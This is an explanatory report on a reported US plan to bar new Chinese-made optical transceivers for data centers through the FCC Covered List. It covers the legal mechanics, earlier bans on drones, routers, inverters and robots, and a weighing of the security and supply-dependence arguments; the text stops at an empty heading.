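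The factory might later have to replace a chip in the module because the chip's supplier had stopped making it. Companies can normally make many small changes of this kind, which the FCC calls "permissive changes", without a new approval. But the FCC stated in its October 2025 order that listed equipment does not qualify, and the prohibition covers any "change in the design, circuitry or construction" of an authorized device. The altered module could not enter the United States unless the FCC waived the rule, as it has for some routers and, in October 2026, for a robot. Chips regularly go out of production, so this restriction could end a model's commercial life even if the FCC took no further action against it.

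A listing would also block many firmware updates by default, even for devices that customers already own, because the FCC treats them as permissive changes. A transceiver's firmware runs on a small processor that controls the laser and other functions, and the manufacturer may update the firmware to fix faults. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, objected that blocking updates could stop users from getting security and safety fixes. The FCC has dealt with this problem through waivers for drones, routers, inverters and robots.

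Copying one of those waivers might not be enough for transceivers. The FCC waived sections 2.932(b) and 2.1043(b), which cover changes to certified equipment. Changes to equipment with an SDoC fall under section 2.932(c), which the FCC amended in 2025 to exclude listed products too. A transceiver waiver would probably have to mention that paragraph for the company to be sure its updates were lawful.

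A new 1.6-terabit module from the same factory could not be imported, except under the small import exceptions or a Conditional Approval. It is a different device and needs its own authorization, even if it uses the same housing and many of the same parts. The company could keep buying the 800-gigabit model while competitors abroad moved to the faster one. The ban's effect would therefore be modest at first and grow with each new generation of equipment.

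Moving production abroad could also bring a module under the ban. The FCC gives the example of a drone certified while it was made in the United States. The manufacturer cannot later move production abroad under the same authorization, because the drone would then become listed equipment. The same reasoning would apply to a company that made an approved transceiver in Texas and wanted to move production to Malaysia.

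A listing stops new authorizations, but data center operators can keep using modules they have already installed. They could also replace a failed module with another of the same authorized model. Congress used separate provisions of the Secure Networks Act to create a program that pays smaller carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and adding a product to the Covered List does not by itself start such a program.

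### Stopping imports of models already approved

Models that the FCC has already authorized can still be imported and marketed until it takes a further step. In October 2025 it adopted a procedure, now section 2.939(e), for limiting existing authorizations. The FCC (2025) described the procedure's purpose as prohibiting "the continued importation and marketing" of listed equipment. The rule took effect on 26 December 2025 and does not stop customers from using equipment they have already bought.

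The agency first used the procedure against older entries on the list. On 27 March 2026, two FCC offices proposed to stop imports and sales of previously authorized equipment that was added to the Covered List in 2024 or earlier. They adopted the measure on 26 June. It affected companies such as Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision, which could not get new authorizations under the 2022 rules but could still sell older models. According to the testing company Element, the ban began in July.

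FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute that supports tighter restrictions, describes the June decision as revoking the companies' authorizations. That overstates the decision, because revocation is a separate procedure that can also end the right to operate a device, whereas section 2.939(e) leaves that right in place. The brief notes that operators do not have to replace their equipment, and that the decision left out the newer entries for foreign-made routers and for equipment from DJI and Autel.

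The import ban may soon extend to newer entries on the list. Goel and colleagues point to a proposal of 17 July 2026 to stop imports of certain previously authorized drones, followed by another notice in August. The FCC had added foreign-produced drones to the list only in December 2025, whereas more than five years passed between Huawei's listing and the import ban on its older models.

A ban on transceivers could therefore start with new models and later extend to those already authorized. Operators would have some warning of that second stage, because section 2.939(e) requires the FCC to consider public comments and the public interest before it limits an authorization. The June decision took three months from proposal to adoption. A data center operator could use that time to stock up on approved modules and tell the FCC what losing them would cost. The agency does not consider that cost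 when it adds a product to the list.

### Parts made by companies on the list

A separate rule on components has already begun to affect electronics with Chinese parts. The FCC adopted it on 22 July 2026, in the same document as the proposals it opened for comment in August. The law firm Pillsbury gives the rule's effective date as 13 October. The rule prohibits the FCC from authorizing a new device that contains a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a company named on the Covered List, if the device would be banned had that company made it. It applies regardless of who assembles the device or where, but it does not affect devices that are already authorized.

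The definition of a logic-bearing component covers almost any working chip but excludes simple wires, brackets and resistors. The FCC took most of it from the existing definition of a digital device, including the threshold of 9,000 pulses per second. An optical transceiver plainly qualifies, as do the signal processor and controller inside it. Several commenters had asked the FCC to cover transceivers by name. The final rule does not name them, which may help explain the September headlines that they were not covered.

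Trade groups complained that the term "logic-bearing hardware" was vague and could cover harmless parts. The borrowed definition largely resolves the vagueness, since manufacturers have worked with it for years, but it does little to narrow the range of parts. The main limit is who made the component, which can be difficult to find out. Subsidiaries and affiliates of a listed company count too, and Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* warns that no central list identifies every company whose parts trigger the ban.

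The FCC enforced the rule within about two weeks, barring two products from sale because they contained components from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, according to the same alert. A new transceiver with a HiSilicon chip could face the same problem today, even without a listing of transceivers, because Huawei's telecommunications equipment is on the list. If the module were exempt as a subassembly, the problem would arise when someone sought authorization for the switch containing it.

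Most Chinese transceiver makers, such as Zhongji Innolight, are not named on the Covered List, so the component rule does not stop an American switch maker from using their modules. A listing of all foreign-produced transceivers would not change this. The FCC wrote that the rule does not apply to companies merely because they make products listed by place of production.

If a determination named Innolight instead, the effect would depend on its wording. An entry for "optical transceivers produced by Innolight" would also block other companies' new transceivers if they contained Innolight chips. It would probably not block a switch with Innolight modules inside, because even a switch made by Innolight would not be on the list. An entry as broad as Huawei's, which covers "telecommunications equipment", could also block the switch.

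If the FCC lists transceivers by place of production, it is less clear whether the listing would block new switches that arrive with foreign modules already installed. The FCC's other component rule, from October 2025, covers "modular transmitters", which are self-contained radio units. Ordinary fiber modules are not radio units, so under the FCC's explanation they should not prevent a switch from getting an authorization. But the revised text of section 2.903(b) refers more generally to "equipment meeting the descriptions" in an earlier paragraph, and officials might also treat the installed modules as separate imports. The determination could settle this by stating whether it covers transceivers inside other products.

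In July the FCC considered a much broader ban, covering components from any company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, even if the company is not on the Covered List. Such a rule could keep Chinese transceivers out of new American switches without any national security determination about transceivers. The agency declined to adopt it, citing a lack of support in the public comments, but left the question open for a later order.

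## How the four earlier product bans worked

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the FCC added four categories of foreign-produced goods to the Covered List: drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots. They are the closest precedents for a transceiver ban. The dates below come from the notices the FCC published with the listings, except the date of the drone determination, which comes from Holland & Knight (2025).

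| Product | Determination | Listing | What the entry covers | Exemptions | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and critical components | 21 December 2025 | 22 December 2025 | Foreign-produced drones and parts such as motors, batteries and cameras; all communications and video surveillance equipment from DJI and Autel | Drones and parts on a Pentagon-cleared list or passing the domestic-content test, both until 1 January 2028; toy drones; Conditional Approvals | January 2026: exemptions for cleared and domestic products. June: toy drones. July: a further year for the January exemptions |
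| Consumer routers | 20 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | Foreign-produced networking devices meant mainly for homes, which customers can install themselves | Conditional Approvals | From April: approvals for individual makers |
| Power inverters | 27 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Since 20 August: foreign-produced inverters that work with the utility grid and have, or can accept, a remote connection | Inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit; Conditional Approvals | 20 August: new definition and tax-credit exemption |
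| Advanced robots | 27 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Foreign-produced mobile ground robots over 4.4 pounds with sensors, a network connection and control software | Fixed industrial robots, medical robots, connected vehicles and some others; Conditional Approvals | October: a waiver for hardware changes to one product |

The FCC listed each product on the next business day after receiving the determination. It received the drone determination on a Sunday and the router determination on a Friday, and listed each product the following Monday. That speed is hardest on companies with a product almost ready for sale. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model counts as previously authorized just because they built it, or even stocked it, before the listing.

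The short names of the categories can mislead. In its fact sheet on the July listings, the FCC (2026) described the robots as "mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds". But the full definition may also cover robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, according to Morgan Lewis, and the 4.4-pound threshold includes the weight of any docking station. The definition of "routers produced in a foreign country" leaves out the large routers that businesses and data centers use.

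### From companies to places of production

The early entries on the Covered List required importers to know who made a product. Huawei's entry, for example, covers its telecommunications equipment wherever it is made. The new categories require importers to know what a product is and where it comes from. Morgan Lewis points out that the government can now restrict a whole category without a finding against any individual manufacturer.

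This approach suits a government that wants factories to move to the United States. The router determination, which the FCC (2026) attached to its notice, cited dependence on foreign production as well as the risk of cyberattacks. A factory in Vietnam leaves the United States just as dependent whether its owner is Chinese or American. Companies also cannot avoid a ban on a whole category by changing their name or selling under another brand.

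But the bans also restrict companies that no one has accused of anything. Two American router brands, Netgear and Amazon's eero, needed exemptions for their foreign-produced routers. The president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argued that the FCC's handling of Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022 was "more targeted" and followed a more deliberate process than the router ban. The criticism is fair about precision, but a list of named companies does not cover a risky supplier that officials have not yet examined.

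The drone entry combines both methods. It covers all foreign-produced drones, as well as communications and video surveillance equipment from DJI and Autel under the law Congress passed in 2024. That law extends to the two companies' affiliates and to their partners in joint ventures, technology sharing or licensing, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. A DJI camera could therefore be on the list even if it were made in an American factory. Officials could write a transceiver entry the same way, with a general category and a stricter rule for certain Chinese makers.

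News reports often describe these as bans on Chinese goods. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* opened with a ban on "Chinese robots and power inverters" and explained only further down that the ban applied regardless of the maker's nationality. Morrison Foerster calls the prohibition neutral between countries on its face but "widely understood" to target China. Reuters may have used "Chinese" just as loosely in describing the transceiver plan.

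### What counts as foreign-produced

The meaning of "foreign-produced" varies among the four entries. For routers, production "generally includes any major stage" of making the device, including design, development, manufacturing and assembly. Read literally, this covers a router designed in Taiwan and assembled in Texas.

For inverters and robots, the government used a test from the Buy American rules for federal purchasing. A product is foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product", which means that it is manufactured in the United States and that domestic components account for more than 65 percent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent for items delivered from 2029. For drones, the same test serves only as a temporary exemption.

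The test counts the cost of components but not final assembly, so high American wages at the assembly plant do not help a product pass. Components of unknown origin generally count as foreign. Morgan Lewis warns companies not to rely on the country of origin they declare to customs, because customs law uses a different test.

Suppose an American company assembles an 800-gigabit module in Texas from parts that cost $400. American plants supply the lasers for $130, other optical parts for $90, and the circuit board and housing for $50. The signal processor from Taiwan costs $110, and the remaining parts from Malaysia cost $20. The domestic parts cost $270, or 67.5 percent of the total, so the module passes until the end of 2028.

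From 2029, the domestic parts would have to cost more than $300. Replacing all the Malaysian parts with American ones at the same price would raise the domestic total to only $290, or 72.5 percent, so at these prices the module could not pass without an American-made processor.

If the laser supplier cut its price from $130 to $100, the domestic share would fall to $240 out of $370, or 64.9 percent, and the module would fail the 65 percent test even though its parts had not changed. The module would also fail if the company moved final assembly to Thailand, no matter how many American parts it contained.

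The threshold depends on the delivery date, so a module could count as domestic if delivered in December 2028 but foreign-produced if delivered in January 2029. The definition does not settle whether a model authorized as domestic could still be imported or sold once it counts as foreign-produced. The FCC's view that a drone becomes listed equipment when its production moves abroad suggests that the company should not assume it could.

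Federal purchasing rules generally waive the component-cost requirement for commercial off-the-shelf products, which would include many standard transceivers. If the FCC accepted that exception, American assembly might be enough. But after revising the inverter entry in August, the agency said that companies must count all components, including off-the-shelf ones. The law firm Steptoe advised companies to reassess their position if they had considered using the exception.

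### How the inverter entry changed in 23 days

Power inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. The 28 July entry covered devices that convert power in either direction and contain components for remote communication, control or monitoring through "Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth, or other similar connections". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the wording could cover a much wider range of power equipment than the security risk justified. Data center operators had reason to worry, since their facilities contain a lot of equipment that converts power.

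On 20 August the FCC adopted a new definition from DoW that covers only "utility-interactive" inverters, which work in parallel with the grid and sometimes supply power to it. DoW took this description from UL 1741, a technical standard for equipment that connects small power sources to the grid. DoW reasoned that inverters that cannot connect to the grid generally do not endanger it, and that operators can usually manage any local harm themselves.

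The rules became stricter for the inverters that remained on the list. The July wording named only wireless connections, so a company could argue that an inverter with a wired connection was exempt. The new definition adds Ethernet and other wired connections. It also covers inverters "designed, equipped, or configured to accept" a communications component, so a company cannot avoid the ban by selling that component separately. DoW wrote that the interagency body already understood "similar connection" in the July wording to include wired ones. Companies that had read it differently could have learned this only from the August notice.

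DoW also exempted inverters that qualify for the Advanced Manufacturing Production Credit, a tax credit for making certain energy components in the United States. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax law, denies the credit to products that include material assistance from a "prohibited foreign entity". DoW concluded that Congress and the president had already decided to treat qualifying inverters as domestic. The exemption helps manufacturers that build inverters in the United States but use too many foreign components to pass the 65 percent test. It also adds a test of foreign ties to an entry that otherwise depends on where inverters are produced.

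*FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) described the change as a reversal. Steptoe wrote, more precisely, that the revision greatly reduced the number of inverters on the list but tightened the rules for the rest. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that ordinary data center power equipment, such as backup power systems, was now less likely to fall under the ban, though some devices might still need individual review. The FCC also confirmed that the ban does not cover rectifiers, which only convert alternating current to direct current.

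On 26 August, Executive Order 14420 declared a national emergency over foreign-produced equipment for the high-voltage power system and allowed the Department of Energy to block or set conditions on certain transactions. These restrictions depend on a product's connection to particular foreign entities and could affect equipment already in service. A large inverter that is not on the FCC's list could therefore still be restricted under the order.

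The changes created uncertainty only for new products. A manufacturer that redesigned an inverter in early August to fall outside the original wording could have found by the end of the month that the redesign was unnecessary or insufficient.

### Conditional Approvals

A Conditional Approval exempts a product from the list, so its maker can obtain an FCC authorization in the usual way. DoW or DHS can grant a Conditional Approval for drones, routers and inverters, but only DoW can grant one for robots. The FCC then updates the list to reflect the decision. An approval can cover a single model or a class of products.

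Applicants for inverter and robot approvals must submit three kinds of information, according to Morgan Lewis:

- **Ownership:** the full corporate structure, every beneficial owner with at least 5 percent, the nationality of directors and senior executives, and any foreign government influence or financing.
- **Supply chain:** a detailed list of parts with the country of origin of each, the origin of the design and software, who controls software updates, and why the company does not make the product in the United States.
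- **American production:** a plan with deadlines for starting or expanding US manufacturing, including planned investment, hiring and factory space, and a named person or office to report progress every quarter.

Approval depends on the production plan as well as on security, so a company with a safe product but no intention of building it in the United States would have a weak application. The government sets no deadline for its decision, and the ban still applies while the company waits. Applications for inverters and robots close on 1 January 2028. A company that materially misrepresents information loses its approval and cannot apply again.

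By 21 August 2026 DoW had approved products from 37 companies, according to the table the FCC (2026) published that day. Eighteen made drones or drone components and 19 made routers. No inverter or robot maker had an approval yet. The approved router makers included Netgear, eero, Nokia, SpaceX and several Taiwanese manufacturers. TP-Link and DJI were not in the table, which does not show whether either had applied.

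The first approvals for routers came 22 days after the listing, compared with 85 days for drones. Some companies gained wider approvals in stages. Calix, an American supplier of broadband equipment, received approval for one router in early May, four more models in June, and two whole product classes in late July.

Router approvals last about 18 months. Netgear's, for example, runs from 14 April 2026 to 1 October 2027. The early drone approvals were due to end on 31 December 2026, but in July DoW made them indefinite as long as the manufacturer follows its production plan and its drone passes updated vetting. If the manufacturer abandons the plan, the drone returns to the Covered List.

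### Waivers for models already on the market

A waiver leaves the product on the Covered List but lets the manufacturer make certain changes to a model that the FCC has already authorized. The FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology grants waivers itself, so a company does not need a decision from DoW or DHS.

The office issued waivers for software and firmware updates to routers, inverters and robots on the day each was listed. The router waiver, like an earlier one for drones, was due to expire on 1 January 2027. In May 2026 the office extended both until at least 1 January 2029, and the FCC (2026) used the same date for inverters and robots. The waivers cover updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", such as security patches. A waiver for transceivers would probably need different wording, because faulty data center modules mainly harm businesses.

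Hardware changes remain prohibited unless a company gets a separate waiver. AT&T applied for one on 11 May 2026 because shortages were forcing its suppliers to replace parts in home routers. The office partly granted the request four days later, in the FCC's *AT&T Services, Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). For one year, the suppliers could substitute memory modules and substrates, the base materials on which manufacturers mount circuits.

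The office relied on AT&T's assurances that the changes would not improve the routers' performance, alter their functions or replace an American part with a foreign one. AT&T also could not market a changed router as a new model. Under the same limits, a transceiver maker could replace a discontinued chip but not turn an 800-gigabit module into a faster one. AT&T made the request on behalf of its suppliers, so a cloud company could presumably do the same for the firms that make its modules.

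In October the office granted its first hardware waiver for a robot. The recipient was Intel, which uses the foreign-made robots in its factories, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. According to the *Covered List Roundup*, the waiver suggests that the FCC will continue to consider such requests while it works on permanent rules for changes to previously authorized products.

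### What a transceiver entry might copy

If officials followed the recent pattern, the FCC would list "optical transceivers produced in a foreign country" and exempt those with a Conditional Approval. The effect would depend on the definitions in the determination. Officials have narrowed each of the other categories, for example by leaving out business routers and fixed industrial robots. The threshold of 3.2 terabits per second that Reuters reported in November could narrow the transceiver category.

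The choice of production test would matter just as much. The hypothetical module from Texas would pass the test for inverters, but if engineers in Taiwan had designed it, the router wording would make it foreign-produced. Officials would also have to decide whether to include components. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* notes that drones are the only category that expressly includes them. An entry for transceivers "and critical components" could restrict the foreign lasers and processors that American module factories need, which would hinder the aim of moving production to the United States.

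Transceivers are less comparable to the earlier products on technical grounds. The definitions for inverters and robots depend on a remote or network connection, and routers provide one. A pluggable transceiver normally has no network address of its own and is controlled by the switch. The inverter definition refers to "monitoring through Ethernet", and it is unclear whether a part that carries Ethernet traffic for other machines allows this. Officials would probably have to write a new test.

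Exemptions might also have to come sooner, because a data center operator may need faster modules for its next generation of AI chips, while a household can keep using an old router model for years. If a ban covered modules already in production, a wait of 22 or 85 days for the first approvals could delay construction. A ban that started with 3.2-terabit modules would give manufacturers more time to apply before customers needed them in large numbers.

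The earlier cases are little help in predicting when a ban might come, because the FCC's notices give the date of each determination but not how long officials worked on it.

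## The national security reasons and the evidence for them

No administration official has explained on the record why the government wants to keep out new Chinese transceivers. The publicly known reasons come from Reuters' anonymous sources, a congressional committee and a think tank. They concern both what a malicious module could do inside a data center and what China could do by refusing to sell modules. There is good public evidence that American data centers depend on Chinese modules, but no public evidence that anyone has used a Chinese module against one.

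### Who has given which reason

In August, Reuters' sources said Chinese firms might steal data, install malware or disrupt service at US data centers. In a November story published by AsiaOne, Reuters wrote that "Beijing" might use the modules in these ways. Both versions are Reuters' paraphrase, but the distinction between the firms and the government matters. Zhongji Innolight counts Google and Nvidia among its customers and earned 90 percent of its 2025 revenue outside China, according to The Wire China's *Zhongji Innolight* (2026), so it has strong commercial reasons not to sabotage its own products. The Chinese government could order it to do so anyway. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and American officials often cite it when they treat a Chinese supplier as a security risk.

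Reuters reported that "China hawks in the administration" had a more strategic reason. They wanted to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei, whose equipment American carriers had built into their networks before the government acted against it.

The House Select Committee on China, led by Republican John Moolenaar, wrote on social media that a "Pentagon-listed Chinese military company" should not be wiring American data centers, and it urged the FCC to "move forward". In the lines Reuters quoted, the committee objected to the supplier but did not allege any fault in the modules.

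In May, before the ban became public, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned about American dependence on Chinese transceivers. Its paper *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) argues that Innolight and its rival Eoptolink supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centers, and that energy providers and telecommunications companies also rely on these modules. In November, Reuters cited a report by the foundation that found the American makers Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace the Chinese suppliers. That finding supports the foundation's warning about leverage, but also the cloud companies' warning about the effects of a ban.

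### What a module can see and reach

A typical high-speed module contains a small controller, which runs the module's firmware, and a signal processor, which cleans up the data pulses as they pass. The controller is far too slow to handle the link's traffic. All of that traffic goes through the signal processor, which usually has its own firmware.

American companies make many of these signal processors. The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026) cites a note by Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, saying that Chinese modules contain chips from Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers and optical chips from Lumentum and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. To copy traffic, a Chinese manufacturer would probably have to subvert an American chip or add one of its own. That makes data theft harder, but the company that assembles a module still chooses its components.

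The module's management connection is limited. Most fast modules follow the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS), which the industry body OIF maintains. OIF's *CMIS* (2025), a white paper, explains that the module and the switch communicate over two wires and that the switch controls the exchange. The switch can read the module's serial number or temperature, turn on its traffic, or install new firmware. The module responds, and it can also raise an alarm through a few dedicated pins. It normally has no network address, so nobody on the internet can contact it directly.

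Cignal AI, a research firm that covers optical equipment, rejects the security case largely because of this design. It argues that transceivers have no external management connection and cannot store or analyze data, and that the operator manages them through a switch that is not Chinese. It concludes there is "no bona fide security risk".

That conclusion is too strong, because the standard describes how a compliant module behaves, and a hostile manufacturer could build something else into the same housing. Modules are also becoming more complex. In February 2025 OIF was preparing electrical specifications for a management interface based on Ethernet, the technology used in ordinary computer networks. Depending on the design, such an interface could let a module's controller reach more of the network than it can over two wires to a single switch.

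### Stealing data

An 800-gigabit module carries far more data than it could store. Some unusual modules contain a small computer. The blogger benjojo described a "smart" module that runs Linux and has 512 megabytes of memory and 3.6 gigabytes of storage, but it carries only one gigabit per second. At 800 gigabits per second, the traffic in one direction would fill that storage in 36 milliseconds.

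A spy could keep only the most useful data, such as passwords or encryption keys, which take up very little space. But picking it out would mean examining the traffic at full speed, which takes processing power that an ordinary module does not have. The stolen data would also have to leave the building, but most links in an AI cluster run between racks, so the module would be sending it to another of the operator's own machines. To reach an outsider, the data would normally have to cross the operator's network and its internet connection, where security staff can look for unexpected traffic.

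Links between data centers are more exposed because their fiber runs through places the operator does not control. But these longer links mostly use coherent modules, a more sophisticated type, and Cignal AI notes that non-Chinese companies dominate that market.

Encryption protects well against this harm. Cignal AI says that large cloud companies often require MACsec, a standard that encrypts Ethernet traffic between two neighboring devices. If the switch encrypts the data before sending it to the module, the module receives only scrambled data, and the switch at the far end can detect whether anyone has altered it. A hostile module could still observe how much traffic passes and when, and which two devices are exchanging it. Encryption that ran inside the module would offer no protection against that module.

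The number of AI clusters that encrypt their internal links is not public, and "often" could still mean that many do not. MACsec also works only on Ethernet, so clusters that use InfiniBand, a competing network technology, need another method.

### Installing malware

Reuters' sources did not explain what they meant by installing malware. A manufacturer could ship a module with malicious firmware or add it later in an update. Such code would at first control only the module. To do wider damage, it would have to affect the switch, which it could ordinarily reach only through the data link or the management connection. The danger therefore depends heavily on how carefully the switch's software handles data from the module. The switch's manufacturer can improve that software without replacing any modules.

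The manufacturer of a standard module cannot update its firmware over the internet. The operator has to obtain the update file and install it through the switch, so its staff can first inspect the file, test it on a few modules or refuse it. But most operators cannot easily tell what the firmware does, because they receive it without the source code.

According to OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024), a 2021 revision of this management standard added an optional way for the switch to read a module's firmware back. Xena Networks, which makes network testing equipment, lists a command for querying a module's security features in its own documentation, also titled *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)*. Reading firmware back helps operators find a faulty or outdated version, but it is a weaker defense against a dishonest manufacturer because the module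 itself supplies the copy being checked.

*With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) reports that consultants disagree about how much this matters. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, took the risk seriously because modern modules often contain firmware, memory and management interfaces. Her concerns included compromised updates and false diagnostic readings. Aman Mahapatra of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech called a transceiver "a comparatively dumb device" and described the near-term espionage risk from current Chinese models as "thin". Their views conflict less than they seem to, because Mahapatra was judging the chance of spying by modules already on sale, while most of Tsukerman's examples involve tampering or unreliable support.

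### Disrupting service

Disruption is technically the most plausible of the three harms. A module can stop working without decoding the data or sending anything out of the building, and encryption cannot prevent this.

A single failure does little damage. If one percent of the modules in a network of 400,000 failed each year, technicians would replace about 11 a day, and large networks can usually send traffic by another path in the meantime. But if thousands of modules of the same model failed together, they could stop an AI training job or take a cloud service offline. A hostile manufacturer has no direct connection to the modules after delivery, so it would have to prepare such a failure beforehand or through an update. It could probably do this only once, because customers would then remove its products.

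Operators could limit the damage by using modules from different manufacturers on parallel paths and by keeping spares. Both precautions require enough modules from other suppliers, so the technical risk of disruption is closely tied to the commercial risk. A manufacturer could cause trouble without any malicious code by refusing to send replacements.

### What security researchers have found

No published research or incident report documents a transceiver that its manufacturer built or altered to spy, spread malware or disrupt a network. *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a guide from the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide, also says that no one has publicly reported a confirmed data-access incident involving a Chinese transceiver supplier. Fusion Worldwide is not an authority on espionage, but the administration has not contradicted this statement.

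Research on related technology shows that network hardware can contain hostile parts. *Reflecthernet* (2026) demonstrates a hidden implant that leaks data from a copper Ethernet cable, and considers the possibility that someone could add it during manufacturing or distribution. In an office, the attack recovered nearly all the data from three meters away. But the cable carried 100 megabits per second, one eight-thousandth of the speed of an 800-gigabit module, and the attacker needed radio equipment close by. The result supports a general worry about supply chains but doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a fiber module in a guarded data center.

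In 2020 SecurityWeek reported that researchers had found backdoors in 29 fiber-optic terminals from the Chinese vendor C-Data. Internet providers use each of these terminals to connect up to 1,024 customers. The backdoors worked through remote logins over a network, which an ordinary transceiver does not accept. The finding is a reason to check Chinese fiber equipment, but it does not show that transceivers have the same weakness. A backdoor also does not prove that its maker meant to help a government, because companies sometimes carelessly leave support accounts in their products.

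The lack of a documented case does not prove that the modules are safe, because few outsiders examine module firmware and intelligence agencies might hold evidence that they cannot publish. But no official has said, even in general terms, that such evidence exists.

### Innolight and the Pentagon's list

The main official finding about a transceiver maker concerns Innolight's military ties. In October 2025 Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, wrote to the congressional defense committees recommending eight Chinese firms, including Innolight and Eoptolink, for the Section 1260H list, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. His department added Innolight in June 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*.

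The legal test for this list is wider than Reuters's description of the companies on it as "military-backed". Section 1260H, part of the defense authorization act for 2021, covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls. It also covers companies that contribute to China's defense industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. A company can count as a contributor by receiving certain kinds of government research support or by operating in a designated industrial zone. The department normally publishes the names without its evidence.

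The department's listing of Innolight is therefore an official judgment that the company has ties of this kind to China's military or defense industry. It does not establish that anyone tampered with a module, or even that the department examined one. The listing is still somewhat relevant to the security case, because a company with such ties may find it harder to refuse a request from the state.

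The list's direct effects are also limited. Fierce Network writes that it prevents government contractors from buying from listed companies, but the law restricts what the department itself buys. Since 30 June 2026 the law has barred the department from signing contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 the department must also stop buying their goods through other firms, except for components. A private cloud company can still buy Innolight's modules. The foundation describes the list as generally the first step toward wider purchasing bans, which is a fair description of its political role.

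In its reported comments, Innolight has not addressed its alleged military ties. In August it said that the FCC had not issued any relevant document, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). In November it did not immediately reply to questions from Reuters. Eoptolink said in August that it could not verify the report of a ban.

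### How far the Huawei comparison holds

In 2020, Congress provided $1.9 billion to help smaller carriers replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The FCC later put the cost at nearly $5 billion, far more than Congress had first expected, and Congress did not authorize the rest until December 2024. In the meantime, some carriers kept running equipment that the government had declared a threat.

Cignal AI calls the comparison with Huawei "spurious", partly because Huawei's equipment had external management connections and transceivers do not. It also estimates that carriers deployed only about $150 million of Huawei equipment in the United States, whereas every large cloud company uses Chinese transceivers. This difference in scale can also support a ban, because if even a small amount of Huawei equipment was so expensive to replace, officials have a reason to act before the much larger dependence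 on Chinese transceivers grows.

But transceivers are much easier to replace. Carriers had to send crews up towers, install new radios and often change the software that ran their networks. A technician can pull a transceiver out of a switch and plug in another. OIF says the modules are popular partly because they are easy to replace and compatible between systems. At five minutes each, replacing 400,000 modules would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 people. Operators would also have to test the new modules with their equipment. Cignal AI says that switching suppliers is not easy for large cloud companies, but that the main obstacle is the lack of factories outside China to make replacements.

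Chinese modules are already embedded, so the reported ban would also come too late to prevent that. Because it would bar only new models, it could at most stop the dependence from carrying over to the next generation.

### Dependence fits better than cybersecurity

In a 2026 note on the July listings of robots and inverters, the law firm Skadden wrote that the published determinations rest mainly on supply chain vulnerability and cybersecurity risk. Officials could cite both reasons for transceivers, but the evidence for them is not equally strong.

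The cybersecurity case was easier to make for earlier products such as routers and inverters. Chinese state hackers had taken over hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States to hide attacks on critical infrastructure, although most were outdated models from the American brands Cisco and Netgear. For inverters, Reuters reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese models. Routers and inverters also have remote connections that an attacker can try to use, which transceivers normally lack. No comparable incident involving transceivers is public.

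FDD's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a comment to the FCC, argues that Beijing has become more aggressive in targeting American infrastructure, both to gather intelligence and perhaps to plant weaknesses it could exploit in a crisis. This general argument is a good reason to worry about China's intentions, but it offers little evidence on whether a transceiver would be a useful tool, since hackers can attack routers, servers and software that are far easier to reach.

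The argument that dependence on Chinese transceivers is a security risk does not rely on the modules containing hidden code. Innolight and Eoptolink together have more than 60 percent of the market for modules of 800 gigabits and above, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026). If Beijing stopped their exports, construction of American AI data centers would slow sharply. China showed with its rare-earth controls in 2025 that it will use this kind of pressure. Two equipment vendors, speaking anonymously to Fierce Network, guessed that the real purpose of the ban was to remove such a chokepoint. The research firm TrendForce also sees reducing dependence on China as the broader aim, according to I-Connect007.

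The ban's reported starting point of 3.2 terabits per second also makes more sense as industrial policy than as a defense against malware. Operators could keep buying slower modules, which run firmware too. Morgan Stanley does not expect production of 3.2-terabit modules to increase substantially until 2028, which would give American manufacturers time to build capacity.

The argument from dependence has weaknesses too. Cutting off exports would hurt China's own companies, since Innolight earned about 62 percent of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. A ban on finished modules would also leave other dependencies in place. China produces about 70 percent of the world's refined indium, according to Fusion Worldwide, and manufacturers of high-speed lasers need it wherever they are. And if a ban took effect before other suppliers could expand, it would cause a milder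 form of the shortage it was meant to prevent.

The ban's scope would also depend on which reason officials choose. A ban based on fear of sabotage would logically target Chinese companies, while one based on fear of dependence could cover foreign factories in general.

### China's reply

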